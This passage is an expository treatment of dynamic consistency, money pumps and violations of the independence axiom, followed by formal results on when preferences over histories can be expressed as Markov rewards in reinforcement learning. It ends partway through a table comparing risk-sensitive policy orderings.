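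Suppose an orange ball pays 1 million, and the agent assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to winning nothing, 1 million and 5 million. Suppose also that the agent squares probabilities, as in the earlier rank-dependent examples.

| Choice after a white ball | Value at 8.55 | Value at 9.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble G | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 | (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.653 |

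At 8.55 the agent plans to take the million, but at 9.05 it prefers the gamble, although its utilities and weighting function have not changed. Before the draw, the loss of certainty outweighs the chance of the larger prize, as it did when this agent chose A over B earlier. After a white ball, the risk of winning nothing lowers the gamble's value by 0.174, but the chance of the larger prize raises it by 0.826.

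This agent violates *dynamic consistency*, the requirement that, at each later point, an agent still prefer what it planned to do there. When an orange ball pays nothing, however, it plans to gamble and does so. Other agents have the opposite problem. A disappointment-averse agent with β = 1.1 and utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2 values G at 0.99, slightly below the million's utility of 1. It therefore keeps a plan to take the million when an orange ball pays a million, but breaks a plan to gamble when an orange ball pays nothing. Lotito explains that any agent that prefers A to B and D to C must break its plan in one of the two cases if its choice at 9.05 ignores the prize for an orange ball.

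### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

A *naive* agent does not foresee the switch. It plans to take the million but takes the gamble if it draws a white ball, so it ends up with lottery B, which it had considered worse than A. It can also lose money. Suppose it starts with B and pays $5,000 to replace the gamble with a sure million. If it then draws a white ball, it will pay another $5,000 to get the gamble back. It ends up with what B would have given it, minus $10,000 if the ball is white and $5,000 otherwise.

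A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choice and rules out plans it will not follow. It cannot avoid gambling without outside help, but it will pay someone to remove the gamble before the draw. If utility rises in proportion to money up to $1 million, the agent will pay up to $9,900, because a sure $990,100 has the same value as B.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a third approach, *resolute* choice. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at 8.55 and carries it out at 9.05, even though it would prefer the gamble if it considered the 9.05 choice alone. It therefore gets the full million without paying anything.

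*Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (Etchart-Vincent, 2002) illustrates these approaches with Ulysses and the Sirens, whose song lures sailors onto the rocks. A naive Ulysses sails close and is wrecked, a sophisticated one keeps away, and a resolute one listens and then sails on. In the story, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast, so he can follow the plan he likes best without a strong will.

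### Hammond's derivation

The economist Peter Hammond turned this kind of example into a general argument for independence. His 1988 paper, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, concerns *decision trees*, diagrams that branch wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs. It considers rules that specify the acceptable options at every choice in a tree, and makes three main assumptions about these rules.

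- If two trees make the same results achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same results in both. Hammond calls this consequentialism.
- At any choice, the agent behaves as it would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
- The rule covers every possible finite tree and always accepts at least one option.

The proof of independence uses a tree in which the agent chooses between A and B with probability p and otherwise receives C. By the second assumption, it chooses between A and B as it would if they were the whole problem. It can therefore achieve either the mixture pA + (1 − p)C or the mixture pB + (1 − p)C. By the first assumption, it achieves whichever mixture it would choose if offered the two directly. So it chooses A over B exactly when it chooses the first mixture over the second, which is independence.

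Hammond excludes branches with zero probability. If p could be zero, both plans would give C for certain, so they would be equally acceptable. The same reasoning would then make A and B equally acceptable, whatever they were.

The assumptions also imply a complete and transitive ordering, and adding continuity gives expected utility. Completeness comes partly from the requirement that the rule always accept some option, so the result concerns what an agent does, not whether it can mentally compare every pair of options.

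Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, gives the argument a different motivation. It starts from Savage's example of a man buying a car for $2,134.56. Adding a radio for $93.85 seems trivial, but the man realises that he would never pay so much for a radio if he already had the car. His regret comes from a mistake he could have foreseen, rather than from bad luck. Hammond concludes that an agent's choices between pairs of options can be extended to behaviour that avoids such regret in every finite tree only if the choices are complete and transitive, and satisfy independence and a strict form of the sure-thing principle.

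This version still relies on the most disputed assumption, that the results at each point should be judged only against those the agent can still achieve. At 9.05, an agent that prefers the gamble would therefore have to regret taking the million. A resolute agent could reply that it has nothing to regret, because it followed the best plan available at 8.55.

### Which assumption to reject

In *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty*, Hammond and Zank divide the argument more finely, following a 1996 paper by Robin Cubitt. Besides dynamic consistency, the argument needs *separability*, the requirement that the agent ignore what could have happened on branches it can no longer reach, and *reduction*, the assumption that only final probabilities matter. Many economists call separability "consequentialism", although Hammond uses that word for his first assumption.

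Etchart-Vincent states the resulting theorem. If an agent has a complete, transitive and continuous ordering and satisfies separability and reduction, then it satisfies dynamic consistency if and only if it satisfies independence. An agent with such an ordering that violates independence must therefore give up at least one of separability, reduction and dynamic consistency.

| Agent | Dynamic consistency | Separability | Reduction |
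|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility maximiser | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Naive or sophisticated agent | Rejected | Kept | Kept |
| McClennen's resolute agent | Kept | Rejected | Kept |
| Machina's agent, described below | Kept | Rejected | Kept |
| Agent that values each stage separately | Kept | Kept | Rejected |

The sophisticated agent counts as violating dynamic consistency even though it never breaks a plan it has adopted. It avoids breaking plans by passing over the one it likes best. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory*, a 2026 essay, argues that rejecting independence does not by itself make an agent inconsistent, and the theorem supports this. But the agent must give up something else to stay consistent.

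### Machina's reply

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects separability, the assumption that an agent will ignore the rest of a lottery once the draw is over. An agent that violates independence values one part of a lottery in light of the rest, so assuming separability assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. Machina holds that a risk the agent has already faced is "consumed (or 'borne'), rather than gone in the sense of irrelevant".

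On this view, the agent evaluates its later options as parts of the original lottery. At 9.05, it still compares the whole of A with the whole of B, including the 89 per cent chance of drawing an orange ball, even though it did not draw one. The values are still 1 and 0.9901, so it takes the million. It behaves like McClennen's resolute agent but needs no willpower, because it never comes to prefer the gamble.

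Machina illustrates the idea with a mother who has one gift and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than give the gift to either child outright. When Abigail wins, Benjamin points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the gift, and asks for another toss. The mother refuses because he has already had his chance. Few people would call her irrational, although she now rejects the kind of coin toss she chose a moment ago.

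Bradley and Stefánsson argue in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that dynamic consistency does not undermine preferences for fairness like hers. But an expected utility maximiser could also refuse, if receiving a gift after a fair toss counts as a different outcome from receiving one without a toss. The example therefore gives weaker support for letting past risks affect choices about money. Nobody has a claim to the orange ball's million, and the agent at 9.05 cannot receive it.

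Oddly, two agents who reject separability and have the same preferences may choose differently because of prizes they can no longer win. Suppose each must choose between a sure million and G, with no further risk in either case. One takes the million because an orange ball would have paid a million, and the other takes G because an orange ball would have paid nothing. An agent that forgot what the orange ball would have paid would not know which option to prefer. The choice also depends on where the agent starts its decision tree. It takes G if the tree starts at 9.05 but not if it starts at 8.55, and the tree could include still earlier risks.

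Most people do not seem to behave as Machina recommends. Etchart-Vincent cites experiments from 1998 and 2000 in which people mostly satisfied separability but systematically violated dynamic consistency. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) found that people who disliked unknown probabilities also satisfied separability more often than dynamic consistency. These results count against Machina's view as a description of behaviour, but a rational agent might still follow it.

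### Valuing each stage separately

An agent can instead reject reduction, as the economist Uzi Segal proposed. It starts with the last choice in the tree, replaces it with the value of the best option there, and works backwards. In the urn example, the choice after a white ball is worth 1.653 because the agent will gamble. The whole tree then amounts to an 89 per cent chance of 1 and an 11 per cent chance of 1.653, and its value is

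1 + 0.11² × 0.653 ≈ 1.008.

A plan to take the million is worth only 1, so the agent plans to gamble and later does so. The agent satisfies dynamic consistency and separability. But if someone offers it the same probabilities in a single draw, it chooses A over B. So its preference depends on the number of stages, even if they all take place within a minute.

Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, found a further limit on such agents when each agent must use the same family of theories for single-stage and multi-stage problems. Rank-dependent agents, and agents that satisfy betweenness, can then depart from expected utility in at most one stage.

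Rejecting reduction seems more natural when the stages are far apart in time. David Kreps and Evan Porteus developed a theory in 1978 for agents that care about when uncertainty is resolved. Suppose a coin toss, held either today or just before payment, determines whether a person receives a prize in a year. Receiving the prize has a utility of 1, and not receiving it has a utility of 0.

In a simple version of the theory, the agent calculates its expected utility given each piece of news it might get today, applies a function h to each result, and averages over the possible news. An early toss is worth ½h(0) + ½h(1), and a late toss is worth h(½). If h(v) = v², the early toss is worth 0.5 and the late one 0.25, so the agent prefers to know early. If h(v) = √v, the values are 0.5 and 0.71, so it prefers to wait. The agent is indifferent between early and late resolution for every lottery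 only if h is linear.

Such an agent satisfies independence for lotteries resolved on the same date, and it keeps to its plans. It rejects the reduction of compound lotteries only when their stages resolve on different dates, and it may have ordinary reasons for doing so. Someone who learns about the prize early can decide whether to rent a larger flat, and someone who dreads bad news may prefer to stay hopeful for a year.

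Indifference to when risk is resolved can also be hard to combine with other reasonable conditions. Economists often want to measure an agent's attitude to risk separately from its willingness to move consumption from one year to another. Kubler, Selden and Wei observe in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (2026) that, for general choice spaces, the standard models cannot combine this separation with both consistency over time and indifference to when risk is resolved.

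### Money pumps

A *money pump* is a series of trades in which an agent pays for something that it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses such trades to defend all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, although its argument for continuity does not quite succeed. Gustafsson assumes that the agent knows about every offer in advance, because a loss that depends on information the agent lacks is weak evidence that the agent is irrational.

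Suppose the squared-probability agent owns a ticket that pays 1 million whichever ball it draws. If the ball is white, a trader will offer to exchange the million for G. Before the draw, the trader offers to withdraw this later offer in return for $5,000. The agent could keep its million by refusing both offers. But it is sophisticated and foresees that it would accept the exchange, so refusing to pay is worth only 0.9901, while paying is worth 0.995. It therefore pays to bind itself, and whichever ball it draws, it ends up $5,000 poorer than if it had refused both offers.

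Gustafsson also gives an argument against the Allais choices that does not depend on how the agent compares G with a sure million. A version with Allais's prizes begins with a coin toss.

| Coin | The agent holds | It can exchange this, for $5,000, for |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | C | D |
| Tails | B | A |

The squared-probability agent would accept either exchange. Before the toss, however, the two exchanges together only add a fee. An even mixture of B and C and an even mixture of A and D both give a 5 per cent chance of 5 million, a 50 per cent chance of 1 million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing. The agent can see in advance that it will pay $5,000 for the same chances. It would therefore pay $4,000 before the toss to avoid both offers, even though it could have refused them for free.

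Both arguments assume separability. They also assume that the agent predicts its later choices correctly and will pay a small amount to get an option it strictly prefers. Finally, they assume that preferences are irrational if they would force the agent into an irrational choice in some possible situation, even one it never faces. This last assumption serves the same purpose as Hammond's requirement that the rule cover every decision tree. Someone who rejects this assumption could consider Allais preferences rational in an agent that will never face these offers.

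The first argument rules out only reversals of strict preferences. To obtain the full independence axiom, Gustafsson must also rule out agents that prefer A to B but are indifferent between a mixture of A and C and the corresponding mixture of B and C. This requires completeness, transitivity and a form of stochastic dominance.

A resolute agent escapes both pumps by refusing every offer, so Gustafsson argues that resolution is irrational. If the descriptions of the options include everything the agent cares about, choosing the option it likes less makes no sense. If the agent changes its preferences to match its plan, it admits that the original preferences were a problem. And if it values keeping to the plan for its own sake, it gives weight to an opportunity that has already passed. Gustafsson acknowledges that this last objection restricts what an agent may rationally care about, which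 a purely formal theory would not do.

McClennen argues that resolution can be better for the agent than paying to be bound, both before and after the draw. A sophisticated agent that pays the trader ends up with $995,000, while a resolute agent that refuses to pay, draws a white ball and refuses the gamble ends up with $1 million. Gustafsson replies that this is a reason to adopt the plan, not to carry it out. At 9.05, the agent has already avoided the fee, and if it considers only the options that remain, the gamble is better.

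Gregory Kavka's 1983 *toxin puzzle* raises the same difficulty. A billionaire will pay a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon that would make them ill for a day. The money arrives before the afternoon, so by then there is no reason to drink, and someone who foresees this may be unable to form the intention. The psychologist George Ainslie suggested that people can keep to such plans by treating each choice as a precedent, since giving in once makes it harder to resist later. This can help someone stick to drinking less alcohol or saving money, but it is less help to an agent that will draw from Raiffa's urn only once.

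Etchart-Vincent doubts that money pumps matter much in practice, because competition between traders would reduce the fees almost to nothing and people who noticed what was happening would stop trading. If so, violating independence would do limited harm, but that does not answer Gustafsson, who takes even a tiny payment as evidence that something is wrong with the preferences.

### Refusing free information

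Peter Wakker pointed out in 1988 that violating independence can make an agent refuse free information. Suppose the squared-probability agent must choose between A and B in Savage's table of 100 tickets, and someone offers to reveal beforehand whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven.

If the agent refuses to listen, it chooses A, which is worth 1. If it listens and hears that the ticket is between 12 and 100, the choice makes no difference. If it hears that the ticket is among the first eleven, it chooses G over a sure million. Listening therefore gives it the lottery B, which is worth 0.9901. A sophisticated agent would pay up to $9,900 not to be told, the same amount it would pay to be bound.

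An expected utility maximiser never has this reason to refuse. Let EU(a | s) be the expected utility of option a after hearing the news s. The agent can choose the best option for each piece of news, and the average of these best values cannot be less than the value of sticking to one option:

Σ p(s) max EU(a | s) ≥ max Σ p(s) EU(a | s),

where each maximum is over the available options. The inequality assumes that listening costs nothing and that nobody else reacts to what the agent learns. In a negotiation, for example, it can be an advantage not to know something.

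Buchak accepts that her theory sometimes recommends refusing free information, but denies that this is irrational. Information can lead a person to switch to an option that turns out badly, even if it makes a good result more likely on average. Someone who cares more about the worst results than an expected utility maximiser does may decide the risk is not worth taking. In the example, listening creates a 1 per cent chance of getting nothing, which the agent would avoid by choosing A without listening.

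This explains the refusal from the agent's point of view before it hears the news. But the risk comes from the agent's own later choice. A resolute agent could hear the news, choose A anyway and lose nothing. Buchak's defence is therefore most persuasive for an agent that cannot trust itself to ignore the news, or that sees no reason to ignore it after hearing it.

### The long run

An older argument for averaging appeals to repetition. In the common ratio problem, $3,000 for certain has a lower expected value than an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. Someone who takes the gamble once has a 20 per cent chance of doing worse than someone who takes the sure amount. If both repeat their choice 100 times, with independent draws, the gambler ends up behind only if fewer than 75 gambles succeed, which has a probability of about 9 per cent. After 1,000 rounds, the probability that the gambler is behind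 is below 1 in 10,000.

The law of large numbers explains this. The gambler's average advantage is $200 a round, however many rounds there are. The standard deviation of the average payment is $1,600 for one round, but falls to $160 for 100 rounds and about $51 for 1,000.

The argument gives no such assurance to someone who will face the choice only once. It also supports maximising the average of whatever accumulates over the rounds, which here is money. Expected utility theory is much more general, and it does not always agree with the intuition about repetition. Samuelson described a colleague who refused an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200, but would have accepted 100 such bets. He proved that an expected utility maximiser who would refuse the single bet at every wealth level the series could reach must also refuse the series.

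Large gambles cause a different problem, because a loss may prevent the agent from continuing. Suppose a person can repeatedly bet everything they own on an even chance of tripling it or losing it all. Each round raises their expected wealth by half, so after ten rounds it is about 58 times what they started with. But they have only 1 chance in 1,024 of having any money left. Repeating the bet makes ruin almost certain, and the high average comes entirely from the unlikely case in which they win every round.

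Correlation can also prevent the risks from averaging out. If a single draw settles all 100 of the $4,000 gambles, there is a 20 per cent chance of getting nothing. Even if the correlation between any two gambles is only 0.1, the standard deviation of the average payment never falls below about $506, however many gambles there are. This is more than twice the average advantage of $200.

The argument does not favour expected utility over its rivals, even when the gambles are small and independent. With utility equal to money, the squared-probability agent refuses one 80 per cent chance of $4,000 but accepts a large package of such gambles, as with Bob's small bets. It values 100 independent gambles at about $311,000, more than the $300,000 it could have for certain. If it chooses a policy for the whole series, it therefore gambles every time, as an expected-value maximiser would, but it still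 violates independence when it has only one choice to make.

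## When preferences over histories can be written as a sum of rewards

The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow any utility function over histories, but reinforcement learning usually requires the utility of a history to be a sum of rewards. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton conjectured that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward that the agent receives. This conjecture is called the reward hypothesis.

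Bowling and colleagues connect the reward hypothesis with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence. They work out which preferences the hypothesis holds for, rather than accepting or rejecting it outright.

### A reward that depends on the whole history

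The four axioms alone already provide a kind of reward. Let u be the utility function over histories, and set the utility of the empty history, in which nothing has happened yet, to 0. If transition t occurs after history h, let the reward be the resulting change in utility,

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t means h followed by t. When we add these rewards along a history, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the utility of the whole history. If rewards may depend on everything that has happened, the hypothesis therefore holds for every preference that satisfies the four axioms.

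Suppose the mining robot's utility is the square root of its total ore. The reward for bringing up 2 units on the second day is then 1.41 if the robot brought up nothing on the first day, 0.59 if it brought up 2 units, and 0.38 if it brought up 6.

Bowling and colleagues note that such a reward generally requires a complete memory of the history, so a limited agent or observer may be unable to compute it. Abel and colleagues add that it may be hard to learn, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length. Most of the field therefore uses Markov rewards.

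### The fifth axiom

Let t·A be the lottery in which transition t comes first and a history drawn from lottery A follows. Bowling and colleagues require that t·A be better than t·B by γ(t) times as much as A is better than B:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

The discount γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and may differ from one transition to another. To turn this condition into an axiom about preferences, they remove the utilities. Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by 1 + γ(t) makes each side the expected utility of a mixture. The resulting axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, requires for all A, B and t that

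[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ∼ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A.

For example, let A be a holiday, B a dental appointment and t a day of waiting. If γ(t) = 1, both mixtures give even chances of the holiday and the appointment. They differ only in which of the two comes after a day's wait, and the agent must be indifferent between them.

If γ(t) = ½, the first mixture gives a ⅔ chance of the delayed holiday and a ⅓ chance of the immediate appointment. The second gives a ⅔ chance of the delayed appointment and a ⅓ chance of the immediate holiday. Suppose the holiday is worth 10, the appointment −2 and the wait −1. The delayed holiday is then worth −1 + ½ × 10 = 4, and the delayed appointment is worth −1 + ½ × (−2) = −2, so both mixtures are worth 2.

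The main theorem of Bowling and colleagues is that a preference over lotteries of finite histories satisfies all five axioms if and only if it has an expected utility representation in which the empty history has utility 0 and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

If we apply this formula repeatedly, the utility of a history of three transitions is r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), which is a discounted sum of Markov rewards.

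To prove the theorem, we take u from the four axioms and define r(t) as the utility of the history that contains only t. In the fifth axiom, we take A to be the history h and B to be the empty history. The two sides have equal expected utility, and multiplying both by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). Conversely, this formula implies that u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) equals r(t) for every A. Writing the same equation for B and rearranging gives the axiom. The revised text of the paper links to a version of the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

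Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number preserves the preferences over histories. Adding a constant to every reward may change them, because longer histories would gain more than shorter ones.

An agent's preferences also determine the discount. If two identical days of work are worth 1.8 times as much as one day t, the discount after a day of work is 0.8, because u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t). Bowling and colleagues use this relation in an algorithm that constructs rewards and discounts from those preferences.

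The theorem covers several common objectives. A constant discount below 1 gives the usual discounted return, and a discount of 1 everywhere gives a plain sum. A discount of 0 ends an episode because later rewards don't count. The plain sum also covers comparisons of average reward when the averages differ, because from some point on, the policy with the higher average has the higher expected total.

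An agent's designer may care about things the agent cannot observe. For example, a mine's owner might value the purity of the ore when the robot can only weigh it. Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to this case by defining histories in terms of what the designer observes. The designer then calculates the reward and sends it to the agent.

### Memoryless preferences

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already derived almost the same formula from a simpler axiom. The axiom, *memorylessness*, requires that A be at least as good as B exactly when t·A is at least as good as t·B, so what has already happened never changes which future is better.

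The formula holds because a preference determines utilities only up to the choice of zero point and unit. The utilities of futures after t represent the same preference as the utilities of those futures on their own, so the first equal a constant plus a positive multiple of the second. The constant is r(t), and the multiple is m(t), which takes the place of the discount factor.

Here m(t) can be any positive number, including numbers above 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that memorylessness is equivalent to their axiom if they allow discounts above 1. Strictly, the discount also cannot be 0, because that would make all futures after the transition equally good.

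Suppose a traveller can reach a town by a good road or a bad one, and leave it by a good road or a bad one. The four axioms allow the traveller to prefer the good road out after arriving by the good road, and the bad road out after arriving by the bad one. Memorylessness rules this out, but it still allows two bad roads to be better than two good ones. Suppose the good road in is worth 2 and the bad one 1, and the good road out is worth 5 and the bad one 4. If the value of the road out is multiplied by 0.1 after the good road in and by 1 after the bad one, two good roads are worth 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5 and two bad roads are worth 1 + 1 × 4 = 5.

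A stronger axiom, *additivity*, makes every multiplier equal to 1. It requires that replacing one past with another never change a comparison between two lotteries, even if that past precedes only part of each lottery. Two good roads are then worth 7, and two bad roads are worth 5.

Under an even stronger axiom, the utility of a history depends only on where it starts and ends. Each state s has a number φ(s), and the utility of any path from s to s′ is φ(s′) − φ(s). Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh say this suits chess, where only the final result counts, but not figure skating, where judges score the whole performance.

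*Beyond Scalar Rewards* keeps memorylessness but drops continuity, which leads to the ordered lists of rewards described earlier.

### Discounts that vary

Both results build on *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019). Instead of ranking histories, Pitis ranks pairs of a state and a policy to follow from it. One reason is that a history does not show how the agent would have behaved in a dangerous place it risked entering but happened to avoid.

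Pitis adds three axioms to the usual ones. The agent is indifferent between policies that generate the same process from a given state, its preferences between plans are the same before and after it takes an action, and the distant future eventually stops mattering. Together with the assumption that preferences do not depend on the past, these give

U(s, a then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)],

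where the agent takes action a in state s, arrives in state s′ and follows policy Π from there.

This example shows why Γ needs to vary. An agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths and can jump down one level at a time but never climb back up. Staying on the high path is worth 50, the middle path 0, and the low path 100. Suppose that going straight down to the low path is worth 80 from the middle path and 70 from the high path, and that each value falls by 10 if the agent takes one more step along its current path before going down.

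With a fixed discount γ, the reward for a step along the middle path must be 70 − 80γ, and for a step along the high path 60 − 70γ. Walking along either path forever is worth its reward divided by 1 − γ. Subtracting one value from the other gives

(60 − 70γ)/(1 − γ) − (70 − 80γ)/(1 − γ) = −10.

With any fixed discount, the high path's value is 10 lower than the middle path's, when it should be 50 higher. Letting the discount differ between the paths solves the problem. For example, each step along the high path can have a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, while each step along the middle path has a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875.

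Pitis also proves that, for any fixed discount below 1, there is a reward under which the best policy stays best and has the correct value. This may be enough for an agent that finds the best policy. But worse policies can end up in the wrong order, as the two upper paths do here.

Meyer (1976) and Epstein (1983) had derived the same kind of formula but concluded that the discount could never exceed 1. They assumed that every imaginable history has a utility and that these utilities have a limit. If a transition with no reward and a discount of 2 could occur any number of times before a good outcome, each repetition would double the history's utility, which would eventually pass any limit. Pitis replies that many imaginable histories cannot happen. A chess program, for example, need not evaluate a game in which one pawn makes the same opening move on every turn. A discount above 1 is therefore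 acceptable as long as future rewards are still discounted in the long run.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel and colleagues considered tasks defined by a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of histories. For each kind, they proved that some task in some environment has no Markov reward that expresses it. In two of their examples, each with two states and two actions per state, no such reward exists, but for different reasons.

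In the first example, the only acceptable policy takes action 2 in the starting state and action 1 in the other state. But an agent that takes action 2 at the start never reaches the other state, so a policy that takes action 2 in both states produces the same histories, and no reward can rank it below the acceptable policy. Bowling and colleagues explain that this task violates none of their five axioms but breaks their assumption that a preference between policies follows from a preference between the lotteries over histories those policies produce.

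Reasonable instructions can also depend on more than the agent's history. Skalse and Abate discuss the instruction that an agent should always be *able* to return to its starting point. The agent need not return, so the same history might obey the instruction in one building and violate it in another where a door has locked behind the agent. A designer who knows the building can penalise every state from which return is impossible, but no single Markov reward expresses the instruction in all environments.

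In the second example, the acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states. If a Markov reward makes both of them optimal, both actions must be optimal in each state. The two policies that take the same action in both states are therefore optimal too, although the task excludes them.

This task violates the fifth axiom. In the second state, action 2 is better if the agent took action 1 in the first state, and action 1 is better if it took action 2. Under the axiom, putting any transition before the two second actions multiplies the difference in their values by a discount that is never negative. The difference therefore cannot be positive after one first action and negative after the other. The problem disappears if the state records which action the agent took first.

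Such tasks also arise outside specially constructed cases. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

They also devised an algorithm that finds a suitable reward, or determines that none exists, in polynomial time. The algorithm needs a full description of the environment, and the reward it finds may not work in other environments. They proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them.

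Abel and Ho (2026) stress in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that results like these depend on how we connect rewards to preferences. For example, the way Bowling and colleagues compare policies when an interaction never ends is only one natural choice. Abel and Ho leave open what other axioms for goals would allow.

### Curved utility with a fixed discount

Most reinforcement learning algorithms use the same discount at every step, which restricts the possible preferences much further. Skalse and Abate consider two Markov rewards with the same fixed discount of at least 0.5. They prove that if the rewards order all infinite histories in the same way, their returns G₁ and G₂ differ only in scale and zero point:

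G₁ = bG₂ + a, with b positive.

The reason is similar to how the competition entrant's choices determined the utility of a weekend in the city. Suppose the worst transition has a reward of 0, the best a reward of 1 and a third a reward of 0.6. With a discount of ½, successive steps get ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on of the total weight. A history of only the best and worst transitions can therefore give the best any share of the weight from 0 to 1, including 0.6, just as a binary fraction can equal any number in that range. Larger discounts also allow this.

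One such history gives the best transition a share of exactly 0.6. Its return equals that of repeating the third transition forever. Any other reward that orders the histories the same way must preserve this tie, so it must place the third transition 0.6 of the way from the worst to the best.

Skalse and Abate were unsure whether the discount has to be at least 0.5. Some lower limit is necessary, because with a discount of 0.1 the first step at which two histories differ can outweigh everything after it. At that discount, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 for three transitions order all histories the same way as rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1, although the two returns are not rescaled versions of each other. The limit matters little in practice, because discounts are typically 0.9 or more.

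An increasing concave function of the return leaves the order of histories unchanged. If the transformed return were also the return of some Markov reward with the same discount, the theorem would require the function to be a straight line. Skalse and Abate conclude that no such reward can reproduce the standard risk-averse utilities of the return (exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic). They print the exponential utility as 1 − e^(αc) with α positive, which would make larger amounts worse, so they presumably meant 1 − e^(−αc). Their result holds either way because it covers positive and negative α.

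### Why exponential utility still fits

The result is different for exponential utility if the discount can vary. Let G be the undiscounted sum of rewards that are never negative, and let the utility of a history be

u(h) = 1 − exp(−λG(h)),

where a larger λ means more aversion to risk. Placing a transition with reward r before h raises the total to r + G(h), so

u(t·h) = 1 − exp(−λr) exp(−λG(h))
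= [1 − exp(−λr)] + exp(−λr) u(h).

This is the formula in Bowling and colleagues' theorem, with 1 − exp(−λr) as the new reward and exp(−λr) as the discount. The discount is between 0 and 1 because r is not negative, and the empty history has utility 0. The preference therefore satisfies all five axioms, and a Markov reward expresses it.

To check this, let λ = ln 2 and consider a history with two rewards of 1. Its total is 2, so its utility is 1 − 2⁻² = ¾. Each transition has a new reward of 1 − ½ = ½ and a discount of ½, so the discounted sum of the new rewards is also ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾.

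For the mining robot, let λ = ½ ln 2. Two units of ore then have a new reward of ½ and a discount of ½, six units have a reward of ⅞ and a discount of ⅛, and an empty day has a reward of 0 and a discount of 1.

| Policy | Expected ore | Expected exponential utility |
|---|---|---|
| Near on both days | 4 | 0.750 |
| Deep on both days | 6 | 0.684 |
| Deep; then near after a find, deep after a failure | 5.5 | 0.688 |

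The cautious policy is best, although it yields the least ore on average. After a large find, the second day counts for only an eighth as much as it would after an empty day. But this reduces the value of both seams in the same proportion, so the near seam remains the better choice and the robot does not need to remember what it found.

Square-root utility lacks this property. As in the earlier example, an agent with nothing prefers a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, but prefers the gamble once it has 100. If the agent gains the 100 in a first step, this reversal violates memorylessness, and varying the discounts cannot fix it.

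Among smooth increasing functions of an undiscounted total, only straight lines and exponentials work if rewards can take any non-negative value. Suppose the agent receives r now and a total of x later. Differentiating u(r + x) = a(r) + γ(r)u(x) with respect to x gives

u′(r + x) = γ(r)u′(x).

Receiving r first must therefore multiply the slope of the utility function by the same factor at every x. The slope is then either constant or exponential, so the utility function is either linear or exponential.

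When a reward is negative, the derivation gives a discount exp(−λr) above 1. With λ = ln 2, for example, a loss of 1 has a new reward of −1 and a discount of 2. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues does not cover discounts above 1, but Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh allow them.

The other limit arises when returns already include a fixed discount δ below 1. The total after a first reward r is then r + δG(h), and the utility contains exp(−λδG(h)) instead of exp(−λG(h)). The agent is less averse to the same gamble when it comes later, so its preference can depend on how much time has passed. Adding the time to the state solves this. At step k, counting from 0, the new reward is 1 − exp(−λδᵏr) and the discount is exp(−λδᵏr).

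Preferences based on the expected utility of the return satisfy independence, however concave the utility function is. There may be no Markov reward on the original states that represents such a preference, but the history-dependent reward from the start of this section still expresses it exactly. With square-root utility and an undiscounted return, that reward depends on the past only through the return collected so far, so adding this total to the state makes the reward Markov.

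## Risk-sensitive orderings of policies that no reward can express

A reward that can depend on the whole history can express any ordering of policies based on expected utility. CVaR (the average return over the worst fraction of cases) and the mean-variance objective can produce orderings that no reward can express, even in a problem with only one coin toss followed by one choice.

### One coin and one choice

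An agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then takes either 0 or 1, which is its whole return. There are four deterministic policies. In each policy's label in the table, the first digit is what the agent takes after heads and the second is what it takes after tails.

| Policy | Return | CVaR, worst half | Mean | Variance | Mean minus 4 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
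| 01 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 11 | always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

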